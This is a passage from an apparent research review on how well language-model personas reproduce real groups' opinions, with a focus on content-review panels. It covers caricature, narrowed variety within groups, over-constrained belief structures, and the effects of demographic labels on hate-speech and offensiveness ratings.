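Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who only want a wide range of answers drop demographic labels. They compared these labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies ("i have a cat named george"). The alternatives produced at least as wide a range, with the biographies doing best on three of the four models and star signs doing well on the fourth. Personas based on star signs may therefore disagree a good deal, but that is no evidence that they represent anyone. This may not matter for escalating cases to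 human review, and the objection does not apply to the personas that Wawer and Chudziak defined by priorities such as free expression.

### Measuring caricature

A persona should sometimes change the answer, because groups do hold different opinions, but it is hard to tell a relevant difference from a caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates its subject's distinguishing characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. They measure exaggeration and ease of identification separately.

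One test of whether a persona makes any difference uses 100 answers on a topic from the persona and 100 from "a person". A classifier is trained on 80% of the answers to tell the two sets apart, then tested on the rest. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the persona's answers are indistinguishable from the default and can't be a caricature.

To find out what the difference consists of, they also have the persona write without a topic. The words that distinguish this text from a default person's answers on the topic define a line with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. The exaggeration score is the position of the persona's answers on this line. It is 0 if they are as close to the topic end as the default person's answers, and 1 if they are as close to the persona end as the persona's text without a topic. For example, if similarity to the persona end is −0.1 for the default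 person's answers, 0.3 for the persona's text without a topic and 0.1 for the persona's answers on the topic, the score is (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.3 − (−0.1)) = 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to the 2023 version of GPT-4. When the topic was computers and electronics, the default person wrote about the topic, while a non-binary persona wrote about identity. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also lower for specific questions than for general topics such as health, which is mildly reassuring for content review, where the persona has a particular comment to judge.

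The score can miss stereotypes, though. Personas described as women scored low, yet when given no topic, they wrote things like a glowing review of a new vacuum cleaner. The method also uses no human answers, so it can't show whether a real group would have differed from the default just as much.

### Caricature in newer models

Later studies add a comparison with real people. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States to describe themselves, their average day and their values. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as personas with the same demographics. People of every race mostly used words like "work", "people" and "time", while the personas from minority groups favoured "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). The stereotypes were also flattering. On a scale from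 −1 to 1, the sentiment of the Hispanic personas' answers averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants.

Part of this contrast comes from the set-up, because the prompts stated the persona's race and the questions to people didn't. A model given only someone's race has little else to write about. But adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the prompts closed only about a third of the gap in variety between personas and people, and the racial vocabulary remained.

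Stereotypes also appear when models invent the personas. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary personas when asked for people with extreme psychoticism, a personality trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness. People in Bangladesh rated human answers above those of model personas in every category tested, according to *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025).

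*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures caricature in survey answers as the share of variation that a trait explains. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones.

Such a figure can come from exaggerating the differences between groups, flattening the differences within them, or both. Say the variance between political groups is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so that politics explains 10% of the total. If a model keeps the groups' averages exactly right but cuts the variance within them to 0.5, politics explains 67%. If the variance within groups stays at 9, the averages must be about four times as far apart to give the same result. The first model would still be useful for comparing groups, but the second would show conflict between them that doesn't exist. Models also don't always exaggerate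 group differences. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated answers were often very similar for groups whose human answers differed substantially.

### Whether more detail helps

Whether a fuller description corrects a caricature depends on the kind of detail added. The two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used made simulations more accurate, but other kinds of detail have made them worse.

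*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Some prompts gave only the user's political leaning, and others gave the user's biography and 30 of their posts. When DeepSeek was given the biography and posts, the share of its replies for Republican users that were recognisably Republican rose from about 45% to 95%, but the share of neutral replies for neutral users fell from 71% to 13%. DeepSeek also used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. Models caricatured users on both sides, especially those on the right. All the posts came from a collection about the election, so the prompts contained little about the rest of these people's lives.

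How much personas exaggerate partisan division can depend on a few sentences in their descriptions. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned answers to the 2020 ANES survey into personas with statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020" and lists of what the person loves and hates. They then asked the personas to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between the ratings of a persona's own party and the other party was about 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the lists brought the gap to the survey's level, and removing the statement of party as well made it smaller than in the survey.

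Removing the lists didn't fix everything. Democratic personas still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas described Democrats the same way. No version matched all the human data that Michailidis and colleagues had. They suggest that surveys make people take positions on things they hardly care about, and that a persona turns each position into an instruction that always applies. If so, a developer could tune a panel to match one figure from the human data and still find that it misses another.

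Having a model write the extra detail is even riskier. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that model-written descriptions amplified bias so much that one type of persona predicted a Democratic sweep of the 2024 presidential election.

### Compared with whom, and used for what

The alternative to a persona is often something less than a representative sample, such as a handful of raters or a reviewer guessing how another group would react. People are bad at such guesses too. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people rely more on stereotypes for groups they don't belong to or know well. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* that models describe lower-status groups as more alike, and noted that people have the same bias.

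This is a good reply to anyone who would replace a persona with an outsider's guess, but a weaker defence of personas in general. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the models exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the human outsiders did. A human guess is also easy to recognise as a guess, whereas a developer may record a persona's verdict as the group's own. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative.

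The harm a bad persona does depends on how it is used. Wang and colleagues object most strongly to using personas for questions whose answers depend on belonging to the group, such as what it's like to be non-binary. They think simulation may be acceptable for labelling datasets that would cost too much to label by hand, or for pilot studies that supplement human participants. By the same logic, a caricatured persona that sends a harmless comment to a reviewer wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, while one that replaces the public's feedback puts the stereotype into the training data.

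Wang and colleagues think part of the objection to personas would remain even if models overcame every technical fault, because developers would still be deciding whom not to ask. They point to studies that blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones, and to relatives and caretakers of autistic people who favoured medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma.

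## How much of the variety within groups survives simulation

Most of the disagreement about a comment can be between members of the same group. Suppose 50% of one group and 60% of an equally large group call a comment toxic. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within the first group and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within the second, which averages 0.245. Across both groups, 55% call the comment toxic, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. About 99% of the variance is therefore within the groups, despite the ten-point difference between them. If the shares were 30% and 70%, the figure would still be 84%.

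A panel with one persona per group can miss this disagreement, just as it would for the Reddit comment about legislators. If both personas say "toxic", the panel is unanimous, although 45% of people disagree with it. Even if each persona answered at random in exactly the right proportions, the two would still agree half the time. The panel needs many personas per group, and they have to differ from one another about as much as the group's members do.

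Members of a group can disagree a great deal even about language aimed at them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women social media users to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures are rough, since each slur had only six to nine raters, recruited through networks for AI researchers, but they suggest that one persona should not be used to represent a whole community.

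### How much narrower the answers are

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured within-group spread in three US political surveys. They gave models each real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then compared the standard deviation of the answers within each party with the human figure. It was 83% to 91% of the human level for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, 56% to 63% for Gemma-4-26B, and 41% (about 17% of the human variance) for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was tested on only one survey. A stronger model therefore doesn't restore the variety by itself, although the comparison isn't exact because GPT-6.1 Sol, unlike the other two models, answered all of a persona's questions at once.

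Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among personas as among people. This was both because the personas varied too little within parties and because the gap between parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times too large.

Simulated answers also vary too little outside politics. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed simulations released by other researchers. In three collections of surveys and experiments, the typical standard deviation of the simulated answers was 49% to 63% of the human figure. The exception was GPT-3's answers to four questions from the American National Election Studies, at 99%. GPT-3 was a base model, so this fits the view that later training causes much of the narrowing. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* reports a similar narrowing in personas' product preferences.

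The broadest test is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which combines 20 datasets and asks models to predict how a population's answers divide among the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an even split scores 0. Suppose 80% of people would keep a comment and 20% would remove it. An even split is 30 points off, and a model that predicts 90% and 10% is 10 points off, so it scores 100 × (1 − 10/30) = 67. If people divide 55 to 45, an even split is only 5 points off, and the same 10-point error would score −100. To avoid such extreme scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average error across the whole dataset.

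The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 59% of the error from predicting an even split. Ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but giving models more time to reason didn't help. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones probably score higher, since the scores closely tracked results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The top five models did much better on DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety conversations, which is the most relevant to reviewing AI outputs. Each scored between 75 and 80, its best result on any dataset. However, the models got these scores by stating percentages for the whole population of raters, not by answering as a panel of personas.

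Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every option is equally popular. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. That corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question, so the training lowers scores on the kind of comment that a panel is supposed to identify.

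Part of this contrast may come from the method, because the base models' predictions came from token probabilities and the tuned models' from stated percentages. The best base model scored only 15.9, so base models aren't the better choice overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning lowers the score by 1.7 points by narrowing the answers but raises it by 6.5 in other ways, probably because the tuned models follow the task better.

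Asking about a specific group instead of the whole population lowered the top models' scores by 1 to 5 points on average. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and about 1 point for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ unusually widely, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

### Opinions that come as a package

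A simulated public can match the spread of real answers on every question and still be less varied than a real public, because it can lack people with some combinations of views. For example, some people want both strict gun laws and low taxes, and checking each question separately would not show that a panel lacks them.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint, which is how closely a person's opinions are related to one another. One measure is the share of all variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension explains. If everyone's position on a left–right scale determined all 52 answers, that share would be 100%.

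The personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's, meaning that one opinion was a better predictor of the others. Holding demographic traits constant reduced this constraint far more for personas than for people, so the models were using those traits to determine which opinions go together. The personas also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and lacked some of the weaker ones. Bang and colleagues found that personas' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's.

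Too much constraint makes extra personas on a panel redundant. Suppose a developer uses ten Democratic and ten Republican personas, and party determines every answer. The twenty personas will then give at most two different answers about any comment. If a comment evenly splits real people in both parties, it will still look undisputed whenever the Democratic and Republican personas give the same answer.

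Personas can also bunch together when their descriptions are long. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies and appearance. The personas filled in a personality questionnaire with 44 questions, so each set of answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space. Xiao and colleagues compared these points with the answers of 2,058 Americans in three ways:

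- **Coverage** is the share of human respondents who have at least one persona nearby. It ranged from 6% to 80%.
- **Clustering** compares the distance from a random location to the nearest persona with the distance from one persona to the next. A random scatter scores 0.5, and tight clumps approach 1. People scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91.
- **Complexity** estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in locally. The figure was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for those same seven models.

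The eighth model, made for role-play, shows why one measure isn't enough. Its personas varied a great deal, but mostly in ways that people don't. It was more complex than the human sample (22.3) and hardly clustered, but its coverage was 6%.

Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 brought little improvement. The models that followed the persona descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated them most. In every model whose personas ranked nearly as instructed, those described as high on a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those described as low, and psychologists consider a difference of two huge.

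Some of this clustering came from the test's design, because the prompts assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait. The invented personas also came from many countries, while the human sample was American. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when Xiao and colleagues gave it profiles of the human participants. All eight models were fairly small or specialised, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models.

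The results changed with the task. The 131 moral scenarios are closer to content review than a personality test is, and on 17 of them one small Qwen model gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. On average, its answers on the five-point scale were about as concentrated as a 91–9 split between two options. Another model, which had answered "3" to 84% of the personality questions, used almost the whole scale on the moral ones. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral judgments, so these personas didn't divide into political camps. There were no human answers to the moral scenarios, so it isn't clear how many of the unanimous verdicts were mistakes.

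### Who disagrees about what

A panel can estimate how many people would remove a comment without knowing which people would. It still matters whether personas capture individual differences, because this shows where their disagreement comes from and whether more detailed descriptions could improve it.

Ahn and colleagues split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If the average rating is 3 and someone gives 5, the deviation is 2. Some deviations are momentary, so the researchers used a dataset in which 2,057 people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61.2% of the variance in the deviations was stable, which is the most a persona could be expected to predict.

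The model explained 5.3% in that dataset, and between 1.8% and 10.8% across all four. Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the models in every dataset. As with group averages, much of a model's apparent accuracy can come from predicting what people in general think.

Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variance, 54.8 came from how a particular person reacts to a particular question, and only 6.4 came from some people giving higher ratings overall. For example, a rater who is strict about profanity may be relaxed about political insults, and a general description of that rater won't include this. A person's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific variance, and the model recovered about 10%.

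More information about a person helped a little. In Peng and colleagues' tests of digital twins, the share of variance explained rose from 0.1% with an empty description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's full survey records. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. An ordinary regression using the same records and other people's answers to the question explained 9.0%. The models therefore probably failed to use some of the useful information in the records, but even the regression explained far less than the stable variance.

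The models did much better when the records were relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific part they recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance, compared with 0.4 on 29 other questions. This is a reason to describe personas by their past judgments of similar comments, if a developer has them.

### Adding randomness

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more spread, but it widens the answers to every comment, whether people dispute it or not. Suppose a model gives "remove" a probability of 0.95 on a comment that people agree about and 0.70 on one they dispute. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each option's probability and rescales the results, which gives 0.81 and 0.60. The variances rise from 0.05 and 0.21 to 0.15 and 0.24. Both comments now look more disputed, but the difference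 between their variances has fallen from 0.16 to 0.09, so they are harder to tell apart with a small panel.

Bang and colleagues detected this kind of artificial variety by asking each persona the same question twice. In one survey, real people who answered again ten days later switched to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Qwen's personas switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases after the usual remedies, which included higher temperature, backstories and instructions to hold mixed views. The correlation between their first and second answers was 33% to 59% as high as for people. Much of the apparent variety was noise, because when Bang and colleagues made most of these personas answer as consistently as people, their opinions again became too closely tied to one another.

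How much it matters that each persona answers consistently depends on the use. Ten personas that each have a 50% chance of saying "remove" will, on average, give the same result as five that always say it and five that never do. Either panel could work for a developer who wants one percentage for one comment, but only the consistent panel could show who holds which view, or whether the people who object to one comment also object to another.

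### Richer descriptions

Longer life stories are a more promising way to make personas differ. Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that many simulations fail because they rely on telling an instruction-tuned assistant to play a role. Kang considers base models better suited because they have learned from the writing of vast numbers of different people.

Kang reports that putting a matched life story before each survey question came closer to the distribution of answers in Pew Research Center surveys than other persona prompts did, including for under-represented groups. A base model generates many first-person stories by continuing a prompt such as "Tell me about yourself". The researcher then estimates each narrator's demographics and matches the stories to real survey participants. If a narrator is 80% likely to be a woman and 50% likely to be aged 30 to 49, the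 match with a woman of that age has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One version of the matching gives every participant a different story and makes the total weight as high as possible.

Bang and colleagues tried the same method with instruction-tuned models, and it overshot. On one survey, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were only 66% to 69% as correlated as people's, and the personas were about 60% as consistent as people. This shows that adding life stories to an ordinary chatbot won't necessarily produce a realistic simulation of the public, though it doesn't refute Kang's argument, which is about base models.

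Model-written detail can also push all the personas in one direction. The Democratic sweep in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* came at the end of a gradual shift across about a million personas. The plainest had only traits sampled from census data. Others added model-written facts such as income and occupation, then model-written opinions and interests, and the fullest were free-form biographies. With Llama 3.1 70B, the census-only personas came closest to the real election result. As the model wrote more of the description, the simulated electorate moved further left, and the voters became more alike even though the biographies looked more individual.

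Unlike these, Kang's stories came from base models that had no demographic profile to fill out. That may protect the stories from the same drift, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly.

A developer can instead choose details known to divide people on the topic, an approach marketers call audience segmentation. *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation* (Qin, Li and Cheng, 2026) surveyed 594 Americans about climate change and sorted them into six groups, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". It then tested six kinds of persona description on Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The table gives the average for the two models. Within-group spread is a standard deviation on a seven-point scale, and the difference between groups is an earth mover's distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

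| Persona description | Within-group spread | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Demographics and 15 traits chosen from theory | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Demographics and 59 traits chosen from theory | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 15 traits chosen by a statistical model | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Answers to 15 climate questions | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Answers to 4 climate questions | 0.74 | 0.15 |
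| Real people | 1.19 | 0.19 |

Personas built from demographics alone reproduced very little of the variety within groups. Mixtral's spread was only 0.02, so its personas within a group gave practically identical answers. Fifteen well-chosen traits worked better than 59. One description best restored the spread within groups, and a different one best restored the differences between groups.

The best results also depended on information a developer may not have. Describing a persona by its answers to climate questions helps when the next question is about climate. The equivalent for content review would be to describe each persona by its verdicts on earlier comments, but real people would first have to judge those comments.

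### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a particular kind of data, can restore spread without making the personas more like the people they represent. In one comparison by Ahn and colleagues, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers raised the standard deviation of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, which means its predictions were worse at matching who gave which answer. Its error on average answers also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

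Fine-tuned models also perform poorly on new material. A model trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.6% of individual deviations in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others, where an untuned model explained 1.8%. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on survey responses takes a lot of human data and can still fail when the subject changes. This seriously limits their use in content review, where the disputes change with the news.

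The kind of training data matters too. Xiao and colleagues found that training a Llama model on literary characters reduced its coverage of human personalities from 47% to 16%. Hu and colleagues had better results from Centaur, a Llama model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. It improved on the base model and kept that model's ability to predict divided opinion, but it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

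### Giving personas lasting differences

Bang and colleagues designed a fix to make personas within each party differ in stable ways. They randomly assign each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among values such as tradition and security, and some issues on which it is more liberal or conservative than others who share its politics. These traits stay fixed across questions. Personas that rarely follow politics depart from their party most often, in line with research on real voters. The researchers then make each persona's answers less random and adjust the totals to match the real percentages within each party.

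With Qwen, these personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8.1%, and their opinions on unrelated issues were about as loosely connected as people's. Among methods compared at nearly human consistency, Bang and colleagues' had the lowest error in the correlations between answers on each of the three surveys, with both Qwen and Gemma. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies didn't work nearly as well, so longer prompts alone don't explain the benefit. The personas still fell short of a second human sample, and results with GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed.

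With this method, personas can vary in a lasting way without a long interview for each one. It would be harder to apply to content review. The prompt has to name each issue on which a persona departs from its party, because those departures don't extend to issues the prompt leaves out. The adjustment also requires figures on how real people answered the question. Pollsters routinely publish these for political issues, but for a new comment, the developer has no such figures and is using the panel to find out how human opinion splits.

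## Whether a demographic label moves a model toward the group or toward a stereotype

When a model is prompted to answer as a Black rater, its rating should change by as much as Black raters really differ from everyone else, and in the same direction. To test this, Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness. Each of the 7,210 texts already had about six human ratings. Each model rated a text without a demographic label, then with the label of a group whose members had rated it. The researchers scored both of the model's ratings against that group's real ratings, using the similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. If adding the label raises the score, it has moved the model toward the group, whereas a lower score means the model represented the group better without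 the label.

### Whose ratings a model matches by default

Without a demographic label, the models generally came closest to White and college-educated raters, and matched men and women about equally well. They scored higher when compared with White raters than with Black raters, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 equals moving about 19% of the probability by one step.

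Part of this gap comes from the number of raters. Five people's ratings of a text usually cover several options, so a spread-out prediction matches them better than it matches a single person's rating. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the base models' gap disappeared. The gap also shrank for the instruction-tuned models, but the predictions of every one of them still matched White raters more closely.

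Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found a much weaker pattern. They compared verdicts from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual people in four datasets, without using personas. The models' probability of agreeing with one demographic group over another was always between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means neither group is favoured. The favoured group also changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with White raters about offensive comments and impolite emails, but more with non-White raters about toxic posts in another dataset. Disagreement among the raters predicted a model's agreement with them far better than demographics did.

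These results conflict less than they seem to, because both studies took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN and found a lean toward White raters there. They differ on whether the lean extends to other data, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't. Their analysis also combined all non-White raters into one group, which could hide a difference specific to Black raters.

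*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models with raters from around the world and concluded that the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers built a profile of each model from the cases where its verdict matched no human's, then found the quarter of raters whose profiles were most similar. About 22% of the young Sub-Saharan men were in that quarter, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These figures barely changed between models when the model profiles came from three datasets other than the raters' own. When the profiles came from the raters' dataset, the percentage of the men in the closest quarter ranged from 13% to 27%, and the consistent pattern disappeared. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias, because the method could be producing such similar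 figures.

### What adding a label does

Labels improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combined opposite effects on different groups. Labels moved the instruction-tuned models closer to the ratings of White people, men, and people with a high-school or college education, but further from those of Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Among single traits, the match worsened most for Black raters, by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A change of 0.074 is like moving 30% of the probability one step further from the group's real ratings. For Black women, the match on offensiveness worsened by 0.087. On politeness, no minority label made the match worse.

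Larger models matched people better overall, but they gained no more from the labels than smaller ones did. The interview format had worked well for Lutz and colleagues on survey questions, but here it made the labels' average effect on instruction-tuned models negative for all 16 groups.

To find out why labels made the results worse, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far a label shifted a model's average rating with how far the group's real average was from the average of all raters. They put ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.05 is 0.2 points on the original five-point scale. On offensiveness, Black raters were 0.052 above the average, and the instruction-tuned models exaggerated this difference, rating 0.080 higher when given the Black label. Women were only 0.003 above the average, but the Woman label raised the models' ratings by 0.039, adding a difference that hardly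 exists among real raters.

But exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the match got worse. Suppose a model without a label gives exactly the average human rating. It is then 0.052 too low for Black raters, and a shift of 0.080 leaves it 0.028 too high, which is an improvement. The label can only do harm if the model's ratings were already too high. On the Reddit comment about legislators, for example, Llama 70B averaged about 3.5 out of 5 without a label, a full point above both men and women. (The Woman label then lowered its rating to 1.2, so a small average shift can hide large swings on individual comments.)

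Across models and labels, the more a label raised the offensiveness ratings, the less closely they matched people's ratings (correlation −0.93). For politeness, larger increases went with a closer match. Without labels, the models rated emails at 0.38 on average and people rated them at 0.58, so almost any increase brought the models closer. But only 5 of the 11 labels moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

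A better score after adding a label is therefore poor evidence that the model knows anything about the group. This also applies to the base models, which overestimated how offensive comments were. Most labels lowered their ratings. The Man label lowered them by 0.044, which brought them closer to men's ratings even though men's ratings were slightly above the human average.

### How far apart two personas end up

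A developer with a panel compares personas with one another, not with an unlabelled model, so errors that all the personas share cancel out. Subtracting one group's figure from another's in Occhipinti and colleagues' results gives these gaps, on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Task and comparison | People | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.075 |
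| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | 0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 | 0.002 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models made the gap between Black and White raters about 50% too large, while the base models got it nearly right. On politeness, both kinds of model reversed the racial gap, with Black personas rating the emails as less polite than White personas did, although Black people had rated them as more polite than White people did. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned models were close to the real racial gap but showed only half of the gender gap. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion therefore wouldn't fix the panel.

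One reason for caution is that Occhipinti and colleagues read the models' answers from token probabilities, which Meister and colleagues found to be much less accurate than stated percentages. Occhipinti and colleagues also checked whether the model's most likely option was the group's most common rating, which doesn't depend on how spread out the probabilities are. The direction of the effect stayed the same in that check for 14 of the 16 groups. Nobody has yet run the same test with stated percentages, so labels may do less harm when a developer asks for percentages.

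The exaggeration can be much larger on political questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation among simulated respondents. Two Claude models and the larger Llama also exaggerated differences between countries on nearly all of the 32 combinations of question and country tested.

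### Personas judging hate speech

Some personas disagree with each other far more than the people they are supposed to represent. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) compared five pairs of groups using comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each group, it took the majority verdict among people and one verdict from a model given a persona prompt, such as "Adopt the identity of" a woman. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the two groups in each pair (0 means chance agreement).

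| Groups compared | Comments | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,697 | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 213 | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 304 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 96 | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 102 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

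The human groups agreed closely throughout. Llama's and Qwen's personas disagreed much more, and Llama's Christian and atheist personas agreed no more than chance. Nemo's personas agreed about as much as the human groups did, except on ideology.

Nemo's personas disagreed with each other about as often as people do, but kappa between two personas doesn't measure whether either one judges comments as people do. Piot and Parapar also compared each persona's verdicts with the real majority in the opposite group, on a larger set of comments. Nemo's kappas ranged from −0.10 to −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Real men and women mostly agree, so a male persona that judged as men do should agree fairly well with real women. The disagreement between Nemo's personas therefore had little to do with how people judged the comments.

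The models also gave conflicting results about which group would object. One comment expressed surprise that the Ku Klux Klan hadn't yet hanged a Black man. Most men and most women called it hate speech. With Llama, only the male persona did, and with Nemo and Qwen, only the female persona did.

A related test measured whether personas react differently to comments about their own group. Black raters' agreement with everyone else rose from 0.47 to 0.67 when comments targeted Black people, while women's agreement with everyone else fell from 0.53 to 0.37 when comments targeted women. Llama's Black and gay personas shifted in the same direction as the real groups, but no model did so consistently.

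Piot and Parapar's human figures overstate how much people agree, because they removed every "unsure" rating and compared majorities, which hide the disagreement within each group. Suppose 70% of men and 70% of women would call a comment hateful. A random man and a random woman would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the majorities of three random men and three random women would agree 66% of the time. With very large groups, the majorities would almost always agree. Two personas that each imitate one individual could therefore disagree more often than the majorities do without exaggerating the differences between groups. But this can't explain the result for Llama's female persona, whose kappa with the overall human majority was only 0.04.

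### Predicting another group's reaction

Piot and Parapar also tried perspective-taking, in which they told a persona to predict how another group would see the comment instead of giving its own opinion. This made a large difference with Llama 8B. The male persona's kappa with real women's majority verdict was 0.17 when it gave its own view and 0.44 when it predicted women's view. For the female persona and real men, kappa rose from 0.03 to 0.43. Predictions by White personas about Black people, and by Black personas about White people, improved by similar amounts. Agreement barely rose when a liberal persona predicted conservatives' verdicts, and Nemo and Qwen improved little overall.

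The new prompt seems to have mainly made Llama better at recognising what people in general call hate speech, rather than drawing on knowledge of the other group. When Llama's male persona predicted women's verdicts, its kappa with the majority of all raters also rose, from 0.17 to 0.37, and the female persona's rose from 0.04 to 0.39. Piot and Parapar suggest that a persona asked for its own view may project the model's default judgment onto the group, and that asking for a prediction partly prevents this.

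The predictions also made the groups too similar. Kappa between Llama's predictions for women and for men was 0.86, compared with 0.65 between real women and men. Amin and colleagues similarly found that their models estimated group averages well but captured little of the difference between groups. Perspective-taking is the better choice for a developer who wants a sound estimate of each group's verdict, but it may remove the disagreement that a panel is supposed to show.

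### Labels and survey answers

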